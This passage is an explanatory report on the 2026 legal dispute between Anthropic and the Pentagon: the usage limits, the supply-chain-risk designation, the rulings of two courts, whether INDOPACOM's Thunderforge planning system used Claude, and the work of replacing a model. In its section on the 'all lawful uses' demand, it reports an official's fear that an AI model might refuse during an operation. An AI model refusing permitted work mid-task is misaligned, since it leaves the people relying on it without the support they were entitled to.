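Most of what Anthropic had agreed with the military stayed secret until early 2026, when a dispute over contract terms went to court. Court filings and officials' remarks then revealed how much the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude. INDOPACOM, one of Thunderforge's first two users, was among the most dependent, but the filings and remarks did not identify the models used in Thunderforge.

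### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The talks over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, began in fall 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

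Neither limit covers campaign planning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had hinted that planning was among the current uses. He suggested that such models could help predict what might happen in a conflict and what the military might need, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. Pentagon officials say that Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. The article does not list the restrictions Anthropic dropped, some of which may have concerned planning.

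Michael's more practical worry was that the software might stop working during an operation. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes Michael's fear that the software could refuse in the next such fight and leave "our people at risk". Anthropic called its question routine. The California court found it undisputed that, before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

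On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, but the company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products endanger military systems, and made the designation formal on 3 March.

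### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court ruled for the company on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had misused a law written to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

The court also addressed Michael's fear of a sudden shutdown. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and cannot read what officers type. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the court noted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not return Claude to any headquarters.

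The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the second law, a broader procurement statute from 2018. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's decision, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2-1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic may be unable to access an installed model, but it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

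A headquarters might use planning software for many years, and staff who tested one version thoroughly would still have to trust the supplier with the next. This is a fair point, but it also applies to every other company that supplies a model, including those now replacing Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

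On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

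### How much INDOPACOM relied on Claude

On the day Anthropic sued, INDOPACOM's Bob Stephenson asked at a conference in Honolulu what happens when you concentrate on one model and "all of a sudden that model isn't available to you". Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* reports that the audience laughed cautiously as people realized he was probably talking about Claude.

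Stephenson had started thinking about the problem the previous September, when the command was planning to become more "model-neutral", or less tied to any single model. "Now we're just going faster," he said. So the command had seen the danger of relying on one supplier months before the dispute became public, but was still addressing it when the ban came.

Stephenson also wanted AI agents to handle related planning questions at scale. Before a ship moves into position to launch a missile, for example, someone has to check whether it has enough fuel to get there, where it will refuel and reload, and whether the launcher and the missile are ready, and each answer affects the others. Thunderforge is supposed to do similar work, but the article does not connect his example to the project.

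Michael, too, singled out INDOPACOM. By late February he had already called it "probably one of the premier users", though the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools. No official is known to have said anything similar about EUCOM.

### Whether Claude was inside Thunderforge

The best argument that Thunderforge used Claude is that there were few alternatives. Ma writes that until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorized in classified settings. Defense One counted two large generative models that the Pentagon had made available on classified networks, and only Claude was among the most advanced. If the same limits applied to every product on those networks, Scale would have had little choice but to use Claude for classified planning.

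It probably wasn't. These counts seem to cover models the Pentagon offered to its own staff, not every model inside a contractor's product. Scale had its own adaptations of Llama for defense customers, and the launch announcements named Microsoft as a supplier. An early prototype could also have run on a less restricted network.

INDOPACOM was also using a language model before Scale won the award. Admiral Paparo told Defense One at the time that the command was "propagating this throughout the headquarters". The model may well have been Claude, which defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. If so, the command began relying on Claude before Scale had the contract. Stephenson's description of a headquarters concentrated on one model also fits poorly with Thunderforge, whose agents use a range of models, according to Scale.

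Claude could also have worked alongside Thunderforge without Scale supplying it, if it was one of the "reasoning models" that INDOPACOM planned to combine with Thunderforge's agents in Pacific Sentry. For example, Claude could have summarized reports that planners then fed into Thunderforge. Officers who used both might not have distinguished between the two products, which could be another reason why some descriptions of Thunderforge list Anthropic as a supplier.

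The California court's findings show that an arrangement through Scale was possible, but not that one existed. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, the month of the Thunderforge award. Other contractors also sold products that included Claude to the government. The court's account of these arrangements doesn't name Scale, but it doesn't name Palantir either, so the omission is only weak evidence that Scale wasn't involved.

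According to the findings, the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to a special usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always contained the two limits that Anthropic later refused to drop. Anthropic therefore did give the military special terms through other companies, which its public policy had left unclear. If Scale was one of those partners, Thunderforge's planners would have worked under the looser rules. Anthropic would have had no technical way to enforce those rules, because Claude Gov's monitoring records risk scores that the company can't see.

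### What replacing a model involves

A language model is hard to replace in any system once a headquarters has built its work around it. People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model, rethink how they share data with intelligence agencies that also use Claude, and check that the new model works as the military expects. Their estimates of how long this would take ranged from three months to a year or more.

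The first job in replacing Claude is to reconnect the data. Claude was the first model to reach classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud service. A competitor that normally runs on another company's cloud may need new connections to the same databases, with the same access limits. In a system like Thunderforge, the agents also need working links to the simulators.

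A model's connections to other software can matter as much as the model itself. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, because GenAI.mil did not work inside an email inbox and other software could not call on it. A headquarters that switches to an equally capable model without rebuilding those connections could lose much of the benefit.

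The next step is revalidation. According to the California court, cloud companies and the Pentagon tested the security of each new version of Claude, gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. A different company's model would need at least as much testing. In the typhoon example, testers would check whether the new model still notices the conflict between the two surveys of the pier. They would also have to retest the whole chain of agents, because a model that summarizes well might still set up a simulator badly.

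Users also have to learn how the new model behaves. Officers who know which of Claude's answers to double-check can't assume that a replacement will make the same mistakes. The Pentagon has trained some personnel on its newer tools. In July 2026, for example, a task force taught Pacific Fleet sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents on GenAI.mil.

The replacement took longer than the lowest estimate. On 10 September, more than six months after the ban, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven, a Palantir system that analyzes intelligence and suggests targets, had switched "months ago", and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026,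 *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, and neither offered test results. Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

### What contractors were told, and Scale's silence

Hegseth's first announcement barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defense contracts. Microsoft, Thunderforge's named model supplier, concluded it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, according to Fortune (2026).

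The narrower ban still covered Thunderforge. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Anthropic's products removed from all military systems within 180 days and applied the ban to all defense contracts. CBS News reported that she would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) shows that the order went directly to the combatant commands. In that notice, the drone maker told its suppliers to comply too.

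A second memo in April moved the deadline to 29 September. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that even identifying that use could be difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude. A planning system with several subcontractors could have the same problem.

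In mid-July many of the largest contractors received an Air Force letter with the same September deadline. Within a month the Air Force told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. It warned that the guidance could change again depending on the lawsuits. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and insisted that the department-wide ban was absolute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But the ban had at least one exception, since the National Security Agency could still use Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally for cyber work.

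Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single model. Scale does not appear to have said publicly how it responded or whether it had anything to remove. Its preference for mixing models would have made compliance easier, but each replacement would still have needed testing. Scale also had a strong commercial reason to comply because it holds a separate $500 million Pentagon contract, though that contract is not evidence of which models Thunderforge used.

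The Pentagon also had more suppliers by then, having reached agreements with other AI companies in May 2026. If Claude had been part of Thunderforge, Scale would have had to remove it by the end of September unless the Pentagon granted an exemption. No exemption for the project is known.
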